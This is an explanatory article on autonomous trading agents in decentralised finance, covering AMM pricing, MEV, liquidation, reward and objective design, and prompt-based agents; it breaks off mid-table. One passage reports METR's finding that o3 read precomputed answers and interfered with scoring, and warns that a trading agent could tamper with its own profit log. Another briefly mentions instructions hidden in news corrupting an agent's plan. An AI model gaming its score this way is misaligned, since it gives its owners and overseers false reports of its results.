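# Autonomous trading agents in decentralised finance: setting objectives, controlling parameters and overseeing their trades

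## What an on-chain trading agent is and how it works

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is a collection of exchanges, lending markets and derivatives markets that run as programs on a blockchain, without a bank or broker. An on-chain trading agent is software that reads market data, chooses trades in these markets and submits them without a person approving each one. The agent trades with its owner's money. A developer, who may also be the owner, builds the agent and runs the system around it. Between them, they have to decide the agent's objective, turn it into settings, limit what the agent can do with the money and check afterwards what it did.

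DeFi is a small part of finance. In January 2025 the European Banking Authority and ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reported that DeFi programs held 4% of the world's crypto-assets by value, and that decentralised exchanges handled about 10% of spot crypto trading (outright purchases and sales of tokens). But DeFi suits software unusually well because its markets never close, every balance and past trade is public, and opening an account requires no application.

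### Blocks, fees and keys

A blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. New transactions enter the record in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, the blockchain where DeFi first became established, a new block normally appears every twelve seconds. For each block, the network randomly picks a validator, a participant who has deposited 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) as a guarantee of good behaviour. The validator orders waiting transactions, runs them and circulates the result, and the other validators run the same transactions again to check it. Nobody can edit the history unnoticed because, as the ethereum.org page *Blocks* explains, every block contains a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the block before it. Altering an old transaction would change that block's hash and every hash after it.

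A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. It can hold assets, and it runs as written whenever someone sends it a transaction. The sender pays for the computation, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. The price per unit is a base fee set by the network plus a tip for the validator. A simple payment uses 21,000 units, and a swap of one token for another uses about 185,000. At 10 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH) and $3,000 per ETH, the swap costs about $5.50, whether it moves $100 or $30,000. For an agent that makes many small trades, these fees can use up the whole profit.

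Failed transactions also cost money. If a contract's conditions are not met when a transaction runs, the transaction reverts, which means the network undoes the transfer but keeps the fee. In the worked example in *Blocks*, a user tries to send 1.2 ETH to a contract, which rejects it. The user gets the 1.2 ETH back but still pays a fee of 0.0035 ETH.

A wallet stores a private key, a secret number used to sign transactions, rather than the coins themselves. The network accepts any transaction with a valid signature, whether a person or a program produced it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, contrasts this with ordinary web services, where a provider can issue a credential that gives access to only some functions. Anyone who has a private key can usually spend the funds it controls, though some newer wallets are smart contracts that can limit what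 a given key may do.

A trade enters a block within about 12 seconds and becomes final after about 12.8 minutes, according to Cyfrin Updraft's *The lifecycle of a transaction*. A block is final once validators with at least two-thirds of all deposited ETH have voted for it, according to the ethereum.org page *Single slot finality*. Before then, a block can occasionally drop out of the chain, but an owner cannot request this. The exchanges offer no remedy either. Uniswap, a large decentralised exchange, documents that no party can pause its core contracts or reverse a trade. An owner who regrets a purchase can only sell again at the market price at that time and pay a second fee.

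### Where agents trade

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of offers sorted by price. Uniswap has no such list. Its traders deal with a pool, a smart contract that holds reserves of two tokens, which other users have deposited in return for a share of the trading fees. The contract sets the price by a formula, the constant-product rule:

x · y = k

Here x and y are the pool's reserves of the two tokens, and k is a number that no trade may reduce. A pool with 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar, has a starting price of 3,000 USDC per ETH and a k of 3 billion. If an agent pays in 30,000 USDC, y rises to 3,030,000. To keep the product at 3 billion, x must fall to 3,000,000,000 / 3,030,000, or about 990.10. The agent receives the difference, about 9.90 ETH, at an average price of 3,030 USDC per ETH, which is 1% more than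 the starting price.

The 1% markup equals the size of the trade as a share of the pool's USDC, and this holds for any trade. If the agent pays in an amount Δy, it receives x · Δy / (y + Δy), so its average price is the starting price times (1 + Δy / y). An order for 300,000 USDC would therefore pay 10% over the starting price, before fees. Uniswap's second version charges a 0.3% fee, as Taylor explains in *Uniswap v2 price impact*, and with that fee the 30,000 USDC buys about 9.87 ETH at an average of 3,039. Later versions let depositors concentrate their money within a price range, and the same rule then applies inside each range.

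An agent can calculate this effect before it trades, but it cannot calculate who else will trade first. Slippage is the difference between the price a trader expected and the price obtained, and much of the avoidable part comes from how blocks are filled. Pending transactions wait in the mempool, where anyone can read them. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025) traces the business of capturing maximal extractable value (MEV) to this arrangement. MEV is the profit available to those who can choose, insert or reorder transactions in a block. Specialists called searchers scan the mempool with bots, and they compete so hard that they often pay most of their takings, in some cases 90% or more, to the validators who propose the blocks.

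Suppose one of these bots sees the agent's 30,000 USDC order, spends the same amount on ETH just before it, and sells immediately afterwards. In this sandwich attack, the agent receives 9.71 ETH instead of 9.90, and the bot makes about 594 USDC before fees. If the order had set a minimum of 9.85 ETH, it would have reverted and the agent would have lost only the gas fee. MEV can also be useful, because searchers who buy on one exchange and sell at a higher price on another bring the two prices closer together. But Algithami expects agents to regularly lose money to harmful MEV because they repeat their actions at scale, often predictably.

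Lending markets let a user deposit one asset and borrow another against it. They depend on an oracle, a service that supplies prices or other outside data to smart contracts: if the oracle reports ETH at $3,000, the lending contract values every ETH deposit at $3,000, even if the report is wrong. The lending protocol Aave condenses a borrower's position into one number. In Aave's *Health Factor* it is

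health factor = (value of the deposit × liquidation threshold) / value of the loan

where the threshold is a percentage that Aave's governance sets for each asset. A borrower with $10,000 of ETH, an 80% threshold and a $6,000 loan has a health factor of 1.333. If ETH falls by 25%, the deposit is worth $7,500 and the number reaches exactly 1. Below that comes liquidation, the forced closing of a position whose backing has fallen too low. Anyone may repay part of the loan and take the same value from the deposit, plus a bonus. For a position of this size the limit is half the debt while the health factor stays above 0.95, and all of it from there down. The gap is narrow. In this example it covers a fall in the deposit from $7,500 to $7,125. Aave notes that liquidators usually need custom-built bots to get there first, so an agent that borrows has other agents watching for its mistakes.

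Perpetuals are derivatives with no expiry date that track an asset's price. Hyperliquid is an exchange that runs an order book for them. Its *Contract specifications* states that hourly payments keep the contract near the asset's price. Traders usually hold perpetuals with leverage, which is the size of a position divided by the money backing it, so a $3,000 position backed by $300 has leverage of 10. The exchange liquidates an account whose equity drops below a maintenance margin. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* gives this margin as 1.25% of the position for assets that allow leverage of up to 40, rising to 16.7% for those that allow only 3.

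Under those rules, an agent that puts up $300 to buy exposure to one ETH, an asset in the 40-times class, at $3,000 is liquidated if the price falls to about $2,734. That is a fall of 8.9%, ignoring fees and hourly payments. Someone who owned ETH without leverage would still have the ETH after the same fall. The leveraged agent has lost about $266 of its $300 by the time the exchange starts to sell its position into the order book. If its equity drops below two-thirds of the maintenance margin before the sale is complete, a backstop fund takes over the position and whatever remains of the $300.

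### The agent's loop

Whatever the market, an agent repeats the same cycle. Here it is for the 30,000 USDC purchase.

1. Read state. The agent's software queries the blockchain for the pool's reserves, the owner's balances and the current gas price. It may also collect prices from other exchanges, or news.
2. Decide. A rule or a model turns this information into a proposed action, in a format that the rest of the software can process: buy ETH with 30,000 USDC.
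3. Check. Ordinary code compares the proposal with the limits the owner or developer has set, such as a maximum trade size. It can also simulate the trade, which gives an expected 9.87 ETH and a sensible minimum to demand, say 9.82.
4. Sign. The wallet signs the transaction with the private key. Abandoning the trade still costs nothing.
5. Submit. The agent sends the signed transaction to the public mempool, or through a private channel that keeps it out of searchers' view.
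6. Settle. A validator puts the transaction in a block. The pool's contract runs and either delivers at least 9.82 ETH or reverts.
7. Record. The agent reads back what it received and what it paid, updates its balances and stores both with the reasons for the decision. The next cycle starts from these figures.

Algithami divides the pipeline into six stages and points out that faults in one stage can affect later ones, which is true of either version. A hostile instruction hidden in a news item at the reading stage can corrupt the plan, and a sound plan can still fail because someone else's trade landed first. Step 7 matters for the same reason, since an agent that assumes a reverted trade went through will base its next decision on incorrect holdings.

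In the usual design, which *State Twins* (2026) calls reactive, every step of the agent's reasoning either queries the chain or commits a transaction to it, so the agent can explore alternatives only as fast as the chain responds. But a pool is deterministic, so anyone who knows its reserves and the next trade can compute the exact result. The paper therefore proposes copying the pool into a local program, where a developer can try a hundred trade sizes before sending one. The copy reflects the pool only as of its last update, and another trader's order can make it wrong a block later.

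### Rules, trained policies and language models

Agents differ most in how they decide. Suppose ETH drops 6% in an hour while an agent holds some.

A fixed-rule bot follows conditions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as selling half of a holding when the price falls 5% below the purchase price. The same inputs always produce the same action, and a developer can read the rule to see why the bot sold. It has no rule for situations the programmer left out, such as a false price from a broken oracle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent-run commerce, calls such programs programmatic traders and reserves the term autonomous financial agent for systems built on language models. The term also excludes co-pilots, which wait for a human to confirm each trade, and advisory chatbots, which cannot trade. Under the broader definition of an agent as software that trades without approval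 of each trade, fixed-rule bots are agents, and they include most of the liquidators and searchers described above.

Reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with a trained policy, a function, usually a neural network, that takes the state of the market and the portfolio and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. During training, the policy trades repeatedly in a simulation or on past data. Each step earns a numerical reward, for instance the change in portfolio value after fees, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely. Formally, the goal is to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later ones. When the price drops 6%, the policy does whatever led to the highest total reward in similar moments of its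 training. It is fast and can pick up patterns nobody wrote down, but the owner can't give it instructions. An owner who becomes more cautious needs the developer to retrain the policy or add external limits, and a policy trained in a calm market may behave badly in a crash.

A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its trades. The developer's software writes a prompt containing market data, the owner's instructions and a list of tools the model may use, then takes the model's reply as the proposed action. Each such cycle is called an invocation. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a system that calls the model about every five minutes for days. Unlike the other two kinds of agent, this one can work from a vague instruction ("stay careful this week") or a piece of news, but it is less predictable. Given the 6%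 drop, it might sell, hold or buy more, depending on how the owner phrased the instructions, and two runs on the same prompt can differ.

Developers also mix the types, for example by using a language model to choose the strategy and fixed rules to place the orders. Whichever type they use, the contract carries out a bad trade exactly as it would a good one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) stresses that the agent's reasoning is probabilistic while execution on the chain is deterministic, and that combining the two does not make the agent trustworthy.

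### How much autonomy exists in practice

On-chain trading agents seem to do less than their advertising suggests. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) grades agents as assistive (they analyse and recommend), semi-autonomous (they execute trades within bounded permissions) or fully autonomous (they plan and act independently). It reports dozens of DeFi trading agents in production, but almost no formal analysis of their security or how they fail. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a wallet lets a model trade without a person approving its trades, but doesn't make the model more intelligent, and whoever administers the server can still shut it down. Sellers of agent wallets often imply, by contrast, that a wallet is enough to move a model up the scale of autonomy.

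*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, May 2026) is the closest look at actual projects. Jay Yu and Danning Sui are at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Yu is also at Stanford. Amy Zhao is at Ava Labs, a blockchain company, and at IC3, a university-based research group. These affiliations give them an interest in how the sector looks. They report poor results, so if that interest influenced the paper, it was probably in the interpretation, which attributes the results to an immature market rather than a flaw in the platforms' model.

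Yu and colleagues began with over 1,900 projects that the data service CoinGecko had tagged as AI and that had trading volume between October 2024 and November 2025, and added a database of venture funding. They kept the 1,035 projects that operate in DeFi, exist mainly for investment and present themselves as using AI. From these they picked ten by hand, favouring the largest in each category of strategy while varying how the projects were funded and how visible their trades were. They do not claim that the ten are representative, so a feature found in three of them cannot be assumed to apply to 30% of the market. They also excluded bots that people run on their own machines, so the study does not cover ordinary fixed-rule trading.

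Three of the ten actively traded with pooled funds: Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena, a live contest between language models. Two put money in passive strategies such as interest-earning vaults. The other five gave advice or simulated trades.

Even for the three, the public record did not show whether software or a person had made the trades. A transaction's signature proves that the right key was used, but it looks the same whether an agent or an employee triggered the trade. Publishing the code does not help much. ElizaOS, the open-source framework behind Eliza, feeds data such as balances and prices into a prompt, lets the model select from a list of actions and then updates the agent's memory. But trading is an optional plug-in, one of more than 90 in the registry, and outsiders cannot see which plug-ins a given agent runs. Yu and colleagues suggest signed logs or special hardware that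 could prove where a trade came from.

They also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and to Virtuals, a platform on which developers had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025. The Virtuals team said most of those agents were basic connections to outside services and few were capable of advanced execution. The Eliza team said language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Two interviews are thin evidence, and the Eliza team's remark is about the models of 2025, which are much less capable than newer ones. The Virtuals team's remark is harder to dismiss because the team had an incentive to overstate what its platform's agents could do.

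*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a public registry where agents can list an identity and collect reviews. By 13 May 2026, it had over 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, roughly 12,000 in all, had a valid registration file and at least one live address where the agent could be reached. On Ethereum, bulk transactions had created nearly half the entries. Registration totals are therefore almost useless as a measure of activity. Even the count of reachable agents is not a count of trading agents, because an agent with a live address may not trade, and an agent can trade without registering.

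Yu and colleagues also measured profits and losses, using a different sample of eleven projects on the Solana blockchain with public treasuries and the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' own tokens. At the end of February 2026, the treasuries were $34.3 million ahead in total, counting unsold assets at market prices, while the token holders were $191.7 million behind. The median holder did not make money in any of the eleven projects.

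This gap can arise because a treasury holds a basket of other tokens, while the holders own the project's token, whose price depends on how many people want it. Eliza's token was worth $2.7 billion at its peak, but its treasury never held more than $23 million. One project, Aiccelerate DAO, accounts for about $166 million of the $191.7 million net loss, from some 10,000 wallets with an average loss of $16,614. The top 1% of profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains, which implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and losses of about $2.4 billion. The method infers trades from daily balances and counts a gift of tokens as a purchase. Since the net loss is small compared with total gains and losses, a modest error in either would change it a lot. The finding that 62% of wallets lost money is firmer evidence than the net total.

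Buying an agent's token is therefore a different investment from giving the agent money to trade, and one can gain while the other loses. Eliza's treasury made a large gain, while its token holders as a group had a small loss. At Truth Terminal, another of the eleven, the treasury lost money while the token holders as a group gained $24.1 million.

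## Writing the objective as something that can be calculated

An owner who tells an agent to "earn a good return" hasn't specified the period, whether to measure the return before or after fees, how large a loss is acceptable along the way, or how to value a token that hardly anyone buys. An objective function is a formula that defines these details and scores outcomes, so that an agent or its developer can compare them. Training a policy requires one, because training consists of raising a score. A language-model agent can trade without one, but its developer still needs some formula to judge whether a change to the prompt improved anything.

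### Wealth after costs

The natural starting point is the change in the owner's wealth:

score = change in value of holdings − trading fees − gas − slippage − borrowing cost

This version suits a trade the agent is still considering, when every term is an estimate. After the trade, the developer can compare the owner's balances, minus debts, with those from before it. Fees, gas and slippage have already lowered the later balances, so subtracting them again would count them twice. The developer also has to adjust for any money the owner added or withdrew, or a deposit will be counted as profit.

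In 1998 Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, wrote the profit of an agent that trades one asset as

P = μ · Σ [ rᶠₜ + Fₜ₋₁ · (rₜ − rᶠₜ) − δ · |Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁| ]

Here F is the agent's position, which is 1 if it owns the asset, 0 if it has none and −1 if it has bet on a fall. The price change in period t is rₜ, the return on a risk-free asset is rᶠₜ, μ is the size of the position and δ is the cost rate. The last term is zero unless the position changes, so the best action depends on what the agent already holds. A weak sign that ETH will rise may justify keeping ETH but not paying the trading cost to buy it.

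Many researchers don't report this term. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents in backtests, simulations or live markets, and only 47 reported explicit transaction costs. Some of the other 33 may have deducted costs without saying so, but readers can't assume their profits are net of those costs.

Suppose an agent has lent $50,000 at 4.0% a year and finds another market that pays 5.2%. Moving would earn an extra $600 a year, or $1.64 a day. If the withdrawal, the new deposit and any swap between them cost $30 in total, the agent needs about 18 days at the new rate to recover that cost. An agent scored on wealth after costs should move only if it expects the rate advantage to last longer than that.

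An agent scored on the headline rate switches immediately, and again whenever another market offers a slightly higher rate. If it switches every three days for a similar gain, each switch earns an extra $4.93 and costs $30, a loss of about $25, while its dashboard shows the best rate available. The gap between rates would have to be 7.3 percentage points for a three-day stay to break even. Larger accounts recover the cost sooner because the $30 is roughly fixed. With $1 million to lend, the original switch pays for itself in 22 hours.

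### Adding risk

A score based on average wealth does not measure risk. For example, one agent might lend and earn 2% every month, while another trades with leverage and has a 95% chance of earning 5% and a 5% chance of losing 45% in any month.

| Monthly score | Lending agent | Leveraged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Average return minus variance | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Fall from peak after a bad month | none | 45% |
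| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | +2% | −45% |
| Average logarithmic growth | 1.98% | 1.65% |

The leveraged agent does better only on average return. Over 20 months, one of them bad, it turns $10,000 into about $13,900, while the lending agent ends with about $14,860.

A variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance of returns from the average return, where λ is a number the owner or developer picks. The table uses a λ of 1, and any value above about 0.42 puts the lending agent ahead. The penalty pushes an agent towards smaller positions and assets that don't rise and fall together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2026) sets out the older version of the problem, which fund managers have used for decades: choose the portfolio weights w that minimise the variance wᵀΣw while keeping the expected return wᵀμ above a target.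 Σ is a table of how the assets vary together and μ is the list of their expected returns. Both are estimated from past data, and errors in them can lead to poor weights. Variance also penalises a sudden gain as much as an equally sudden loss, though few owners would consider them equally bad.

Drawdown is the fall from the highest value an account has reached. A 20% limit rules out the leveraged agent, whose one bad month takes its drawdown to 45%. The limit also makes an agent more cautious as losses accumulate, since each loss brings it closer to having to stop. The drawback is that an agent that stops at the limit has sold after a fall and can't take part in a recovery. Drawdown is also awkward to train on because it depends on the whole path of the account rather than on the latest trade. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) calls minimising the maximum drawdown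 cumbersome and instead optimises a ratio based on downside deviation, which counts only returns below a target.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result in the worst cases, usually the worst 5%. An agent with this objective gives up ordinary profit to make rare disasters smaller, for example by hedging or staying out of the market. CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends on only a small part of the data. In 100 days of trading, the worst 5% is five days, and if none of them was a crash, the score contains no information about crashes.

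Logarithmic wealth replaces each dollar total with its logarithm before averaging. Halving the account then lowers the score by as much as doubling it raises the score. This matches how compounding works, since an agent that loses 50% needs a 100% gain to recover. Losing everything scores minus infinity, so an agent that maximises this average never stakes the whole account on a trade that could wipe it out. Kelly sizing, a rule for how much to bet, comes from this objective. The account's value can still swing widely under this rule, and an owner who needs the money next month may prefer a stricter formula.

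### A reward for every step

The usual measure of return for the risk taken is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. But it describes a whole period, so a developer can't tell from an annual figure whether a particular purchase was a good idea. Training a policy requires feedback much more often than once a year.

Moody and Saffell use the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return raises or lowers a running Sharpe ratio. The running version takes the risk-free rate as zero and keeps two moving averages, A for returns and B for squared returns. After each return Rₜ, the agent receives the reward

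Dₜ = (Bₜ₋₁ · ΔAₜ − ½ · Aₜ₋₁ · ΔBₜ) / (Bₜ₋₁ − Aₜ₋₁²)^(3/2)

where ΔAₜ = Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁ and ΔBₜ = Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁. The software then updates the averages, adding η · ΔAₜ to A and η · ΔBₜ to B. The number η sets how quickly old returns fade. Sood and colleagues, who use the same reward on daily data, set it to about 1/252, because a year has about 252 trading days on the stock market.

Suppose an agent has averaged 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 1%. A day at +1% then earns a reward of 0.91, and a day at −1% earns −1.11. A 10% gain earns 5.05, which is about the maximum. A 20% gain earns only 0.15, because the jump raises the measured risk almost as much as the average. A 25% gain earns −6.05, which is worse than the −4.89 for a 4% loss. This hardly matters for a stock index, but small crypto tokens do sometimes rise 25% in a day, and a policy trained on this reward would learn to avoid them even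 if they never fell.

Moody and Saffell trained a system on this reward to choose between the S&P 500 and US Treasury bills each month, and retrained it every year on the previous 20 years. The system had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83 over the test period, 1970 to 1994, with a cost of 0.5% per trade, compared with 0.34 for holding the index. A second system, which used a different learning method, traded more often and reached 0.63. These are simulated results from one market, and they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the learning method. The more relevant comparison comes from related work by Moody and co-authors, in which agents trained on the differential Sharpe ratio gave more consistent results than agents trained on profit, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021).

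The differential ratio is still an approximation. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way to train on the exact Sharpe ratio. The exact ratio clearly did better in the years used for training, but that is of little use to an owner because the paper leaves overfitting unsolved, meaning that an agent can learn accidents of past data that won't recur.

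### Scoring a liquidity provider

An agent can also earn fees as a liquidity provider, one of the users whose deposits make up a pool. Changes in the price of ETH usually affect such an agent's wealth much more than the fees do, so wealth alone is a poor measure of how well it provides liquidity. To measure that, the developer has to compare the agent's position with another use of the same tokens, and the score depends on which use the developer chooses.

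If the price of ETH on other exchanges jumps from $3,000 to $3,150, the price in the earlier pool of 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC stays at $3,000 until someone trades. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, buy about 24.1 ETH from the pool for $74,085 and sell it elsewhere for $75,915. Ignoring fees, the depositors are $1,830 worse off than if they had kept their tokens in a wallet. This shortfall is called impermanent loss because it disappears if the price returns to $3,000 and the pool gets its ETH back.

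The arbitrageurs keep their profits, though, and make another $1,785 as the price falls. Loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR), proposed by Jason Milionis and co-authors, counts both profits. It compares the pool with a trader who makes the same purchases and sales at outside market prices. That trader would have sold 24.1 ETH at $3,150 and bought it back at $3,000, gaining $3,615. The pool's depositors made the same trades at worse prices and gained nothing. Over this round trip, impermanent loss is zero and LVR is $3,615.

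For a pool with the constant-product rule, LVR has a simple formula:

LVR per unit of time = σ²/8 × value of the pool

where σ is the volatility of the price over that unit of time. If ETH's daily volatility is 5%, the cost is 0.05²/8, about 3.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a day. On a $50,000 deposit that is $15.63 a day. A pool that charges 0.3% per trade has to trade about 10% of its value every day for the fees to cover it. Because volatility enters as a square, 10% daily volatility costs four times as much.

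Concentrating the deposit in a narrow price range magnifies the cost. *Improving DeFi Accessibility through Efficient Liquidity Provisioning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Brini, 2025) gives formulas for the value and LVR of such a position. For a range from 9% below the current price to 10% above it, the formulas give an LVR of about 67 basis points a day while the price stays inside the range. This is more than 21 times the figure for the whole pool. Fee income per dollar rises by about the same factor. An agent scored on fees alone would therefore choose the narrowest range available and appear to perform very well, because its score would exclude LVR.

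Xu and Brini trained agents with a reward of fees minus LVR minus gas, with gas set at $5. They used hourly data from an ETH/USDC pool between May 2021 and January 2024. Every hour, the agent could keep its price range or pay to set a new one around the current price. They trained on about ten months at a time, kept the best of 50 agents and tested it on the next two months. The selected agent beat a passive strategy in 7 of 11 test periods. *Adaptive Dueling Double Deep Q-networks in Uniswap V3 Replication and Extension* (2025) uses a reward with the same three parts.

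That result is weaker than it sounds. The passive strategy used a range of about 0.5% on either side of the price and reset it only every 500 hours, so it would often have earned no fees. About three-quarters of the trained agent's total advantage came from the first test period, in which it scored $17,893. That score was higher than the value of its deposit, which was two ETH and a roughly equal value of USDC at a time when ETH cost less than $4,000, so the simulation probably credits fees too generously. The passive strategy scored higher over the last six periods combined. The reward also leaves out changes in the value of the ETH, so the agent can have a good score while its owner loses money.

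A more recent experiment compares objectives directly. Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Liquidity Provision*, trained agents in a simulated market where each started with 1,000 USDC. The basic reward was fees minus impermanent loss minus gas. A second group had an additional penalty,

φ · (y − ŷ)²

added up over time, where y is the amount of ETH held, ŷ is a target amount and φ sets the strength of the penalty. The target is essential. As the paper notes, without it the penalty would essentially force the agent to sell its ETH, because zero would be the safest amount to hold.

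Each agent ran on 1,000 simulated price paths. With medium volatility and gas costs, agents with the penalty made about 4 USDC less on average, but their 5% CVaR improved by about 27 USDC. For the version that could choose the width of its range, the average fell from 5.33 to 1.49 and the CVaR rose from −36.51 to −9.14. Many owners would accept that exchange. In the calm market, however, the same penalty lowered both this agent's average, from 42.31 to 30.36, and its CVaR, from 6.08 to 3.07. The penalty depends on how much ETH the agent holds, which is only a proxy for the losses the owner worries about, and here it cost money without reducing them.

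In the harshest market, the agents with the penalty mostly learned not to deposit anything. Their average profit was zero and their CVaR was close to zero, while the agents without the penalty had a CVaR below −50. Staying out was the right response to the formula, though an owner who expected a working liquidity provider might mistake it for a fault.

Training did not always beat simpler methods. In the calm market, a rule that reset a narrow range after a fixed number of trades earned as much on average as the best trained agent. In the medium market, a formula from earlier research earned the most on average, though the researchers let it trade without paying gas. Chionas and colleagues also tested each agent in the same kind of market it had trained in, whereas nobody can know in advance which kind a real agent will face.

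### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A formula can include every cost and still reward behaviour the owner would object to, often because of the prices it uses. Suppose an agent spends 30,000 USDC on ETH in the pool described above, which charges 0.3%. It receives 9.87 ETH, and its purchase pushes the pool's price up to about 3,060. At that price its ETH is worth $30,209, an apparent profit of $209. If it sold the ETH straight back, it would get $29,822, a loss of $178 before gas. An objective that values holdings at the pool's latest price therefore rewards the agent for buying, especially in small pools, where each purchase moves the price furthest. Valuing a holding at what the agent would receive for selling all of it fixes this problem.

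This problem affects real accounts. The $34.3 million treasury gain that Yu and colleagues reported depends on quoted prices, and they found that every project's top treasury positions included tokens with a total market value below $10 million. A treasury that tried to sell a large holding of such a token would receive much less than the quoted price.

Tokens paid as rewards cause a similar error. Many DeFi markets top up their interest with their own token. Suppose a vault advertises 12%, of which 3% is in USDC and 9% is in the vault's token, and the token loses 70% of its value before the agent sells it. The true return is 5.7%, less than the 7% available in a plain lending market, but an agent that counts reward tokens at face value will choose the vault.

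Scoring on trading volume is worse, because an agent can produce volume at will. The purchase and sale above lose $178 plus gas but add almost $60,000 to total volume. Yu and colleagues point out that platforms earn fees on volume whatever happens to their users, so an owner should be wary of an objective supplied by a platform that charges per trade.

An agent can raise its win rate, the share of its trades that make money, by selling every holding that shows a small gain and never selling one that shows a loss, since an open position doesn't yet count as a losing trade. A high win rate also doesn't guarantee faster growth. The leveraged agent described earlier makes money in 95% of months, but its capital still grows more slowly than that of the agent that lends.

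It also looks excellent over short periods. It has a 54% chance of getting through a year without its bad month, and in such a year it turns $10,000 into $17,959 while the lending agent reaches $12,682. A developer who chose between the two on one year's results would probably pick the wrong one. Adding CVaR to the objective wouldn't help after such a year, because the worst 5% of months on record would all be gains of 5%. The danger wouldn't show in the agent's results, so the developer would have to look at its leverage and work out what a large price fall would do.

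Specification gaming means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It doesn't require an intention to cheat. If buying illiquid tokens at ever higher prices raised the reward during training, the policy will do more of it.

Language models can also tamper with the scoring system. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that it had asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster program. The model's code looked up the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, then kept the software from timing it accurately. This programming example doesn't show how often a trading agent would do something similar, but an agent that can write to its own profit log, or choose which price feed values its holdings, could tamper with its score too. The developer can prevent this by computing the score from on-chain balances, in a separate program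 that the agent can't change.

### What to leave out of the formula

Each of these faults has a fix, which suggests that a careful enough formula might be all an owner needs. In principle, a developer can turn any wish into a penalty. For example, the developer can subtract an amount for leverage if the owner dislikes it, or $500 for each purchase of a token the owner wants avoided. The advantage is that everything ends up in a single number, so the agent can weigh a small breach of one wish against a large gain on another.

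Penalties are a poor way to express some wishes, because the agent can break the rule whenever that looks profitable enough. If the penalty for buying a forbidden token is $500, the agent will buy it whenever it expects to make more than $500. Raising the penalty to $50,000 makes this rarer, but an agent that wrongly expects a profit of $60,000 will still go ahead, and the owner most needs the ban when the agent is most wrong about a token. An owner who says "don't touch my savings account" means that the agent may not use it, however much it expects to make. The same goes for the law. An agent shouldn't trade with itself to make a token look popular, even if it would earn more than the expected fine.

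Wishes of this kind belong in constraints, which remove an action from the list of choices instead of lowering its score. Even the research on better formulas depends on constraints. Sood and colleagues forbid negative portfolio weights, so their agent cannot bet on a price falling, and require the weights to add up to one, so it cannot borrow. Chionas and colleagues let their agents place money only within 15 price steps of the current price. Neither group relies on the agent to learn these limits from its reward. In a live system, the developer can enforce similar constraints with a hard limit, which is a restriction in code outside the model that the model's output cannot override.

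Constraints also have weaknesses. Code can enforce "no leverage above 2" or "only these twelve tokens", but it can't enforce "nothing illegal" until someone has translated the law into checks on addresses, tokens and amounts, and the translation will miss things. A rigid limit can also do harm, as when a drawdown rule forces a sale at the bottom of a brief crash. A penalty works better for things the owner would accept more of for enough money, such as gas or ordinary price swings. To choose between a constraint and a penalty, a developer can ask the owner how much profit would make a breach acceptable. If the owner names a figure, the developer can put it into the formula as a penalty.

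## Turning an owner's wishes into prompts and settings

A language-model agent usually has no objective function, so the model has to infer its goal from its prompt, which combines the owner's written instructions and settings with the developer's standing text. The stated goal can be very short. In the Alpha Arena contest in October 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade perpetuals on Hyperliquid, and their only goal was to maximise profit.

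*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by Nof1, the company that ran the contest, describes how differently the models behaved where their instructions left room for choice. With the same prompt template and data, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro bet on falling prices much more often than the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever did. Nobody had asked for either behaviour. Nof1 also found that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt had large effects.

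*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), a study of prompts in general, tested 60 requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but they did so inconsistently, and a model update could make the results worse. Putting every requirement into one prompt also hurt performance, because models have trouble following long, complex instructions. A developer therefore has to decide which of the owner's wishes to put in the prompt, which to turn into settings and which to enforce in code.

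### The two DXRG systems

The largest records of how owners' wishes become prompts and settings come from DX Research Group (DXRG), which built and runs the systems it studies. Its figures come mostly from its own logs, and it has a stake in the results. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* covers the first system, DX Terminal Pro. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) compares it with its successor, DXAP.

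| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 days, 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026, and still running then |
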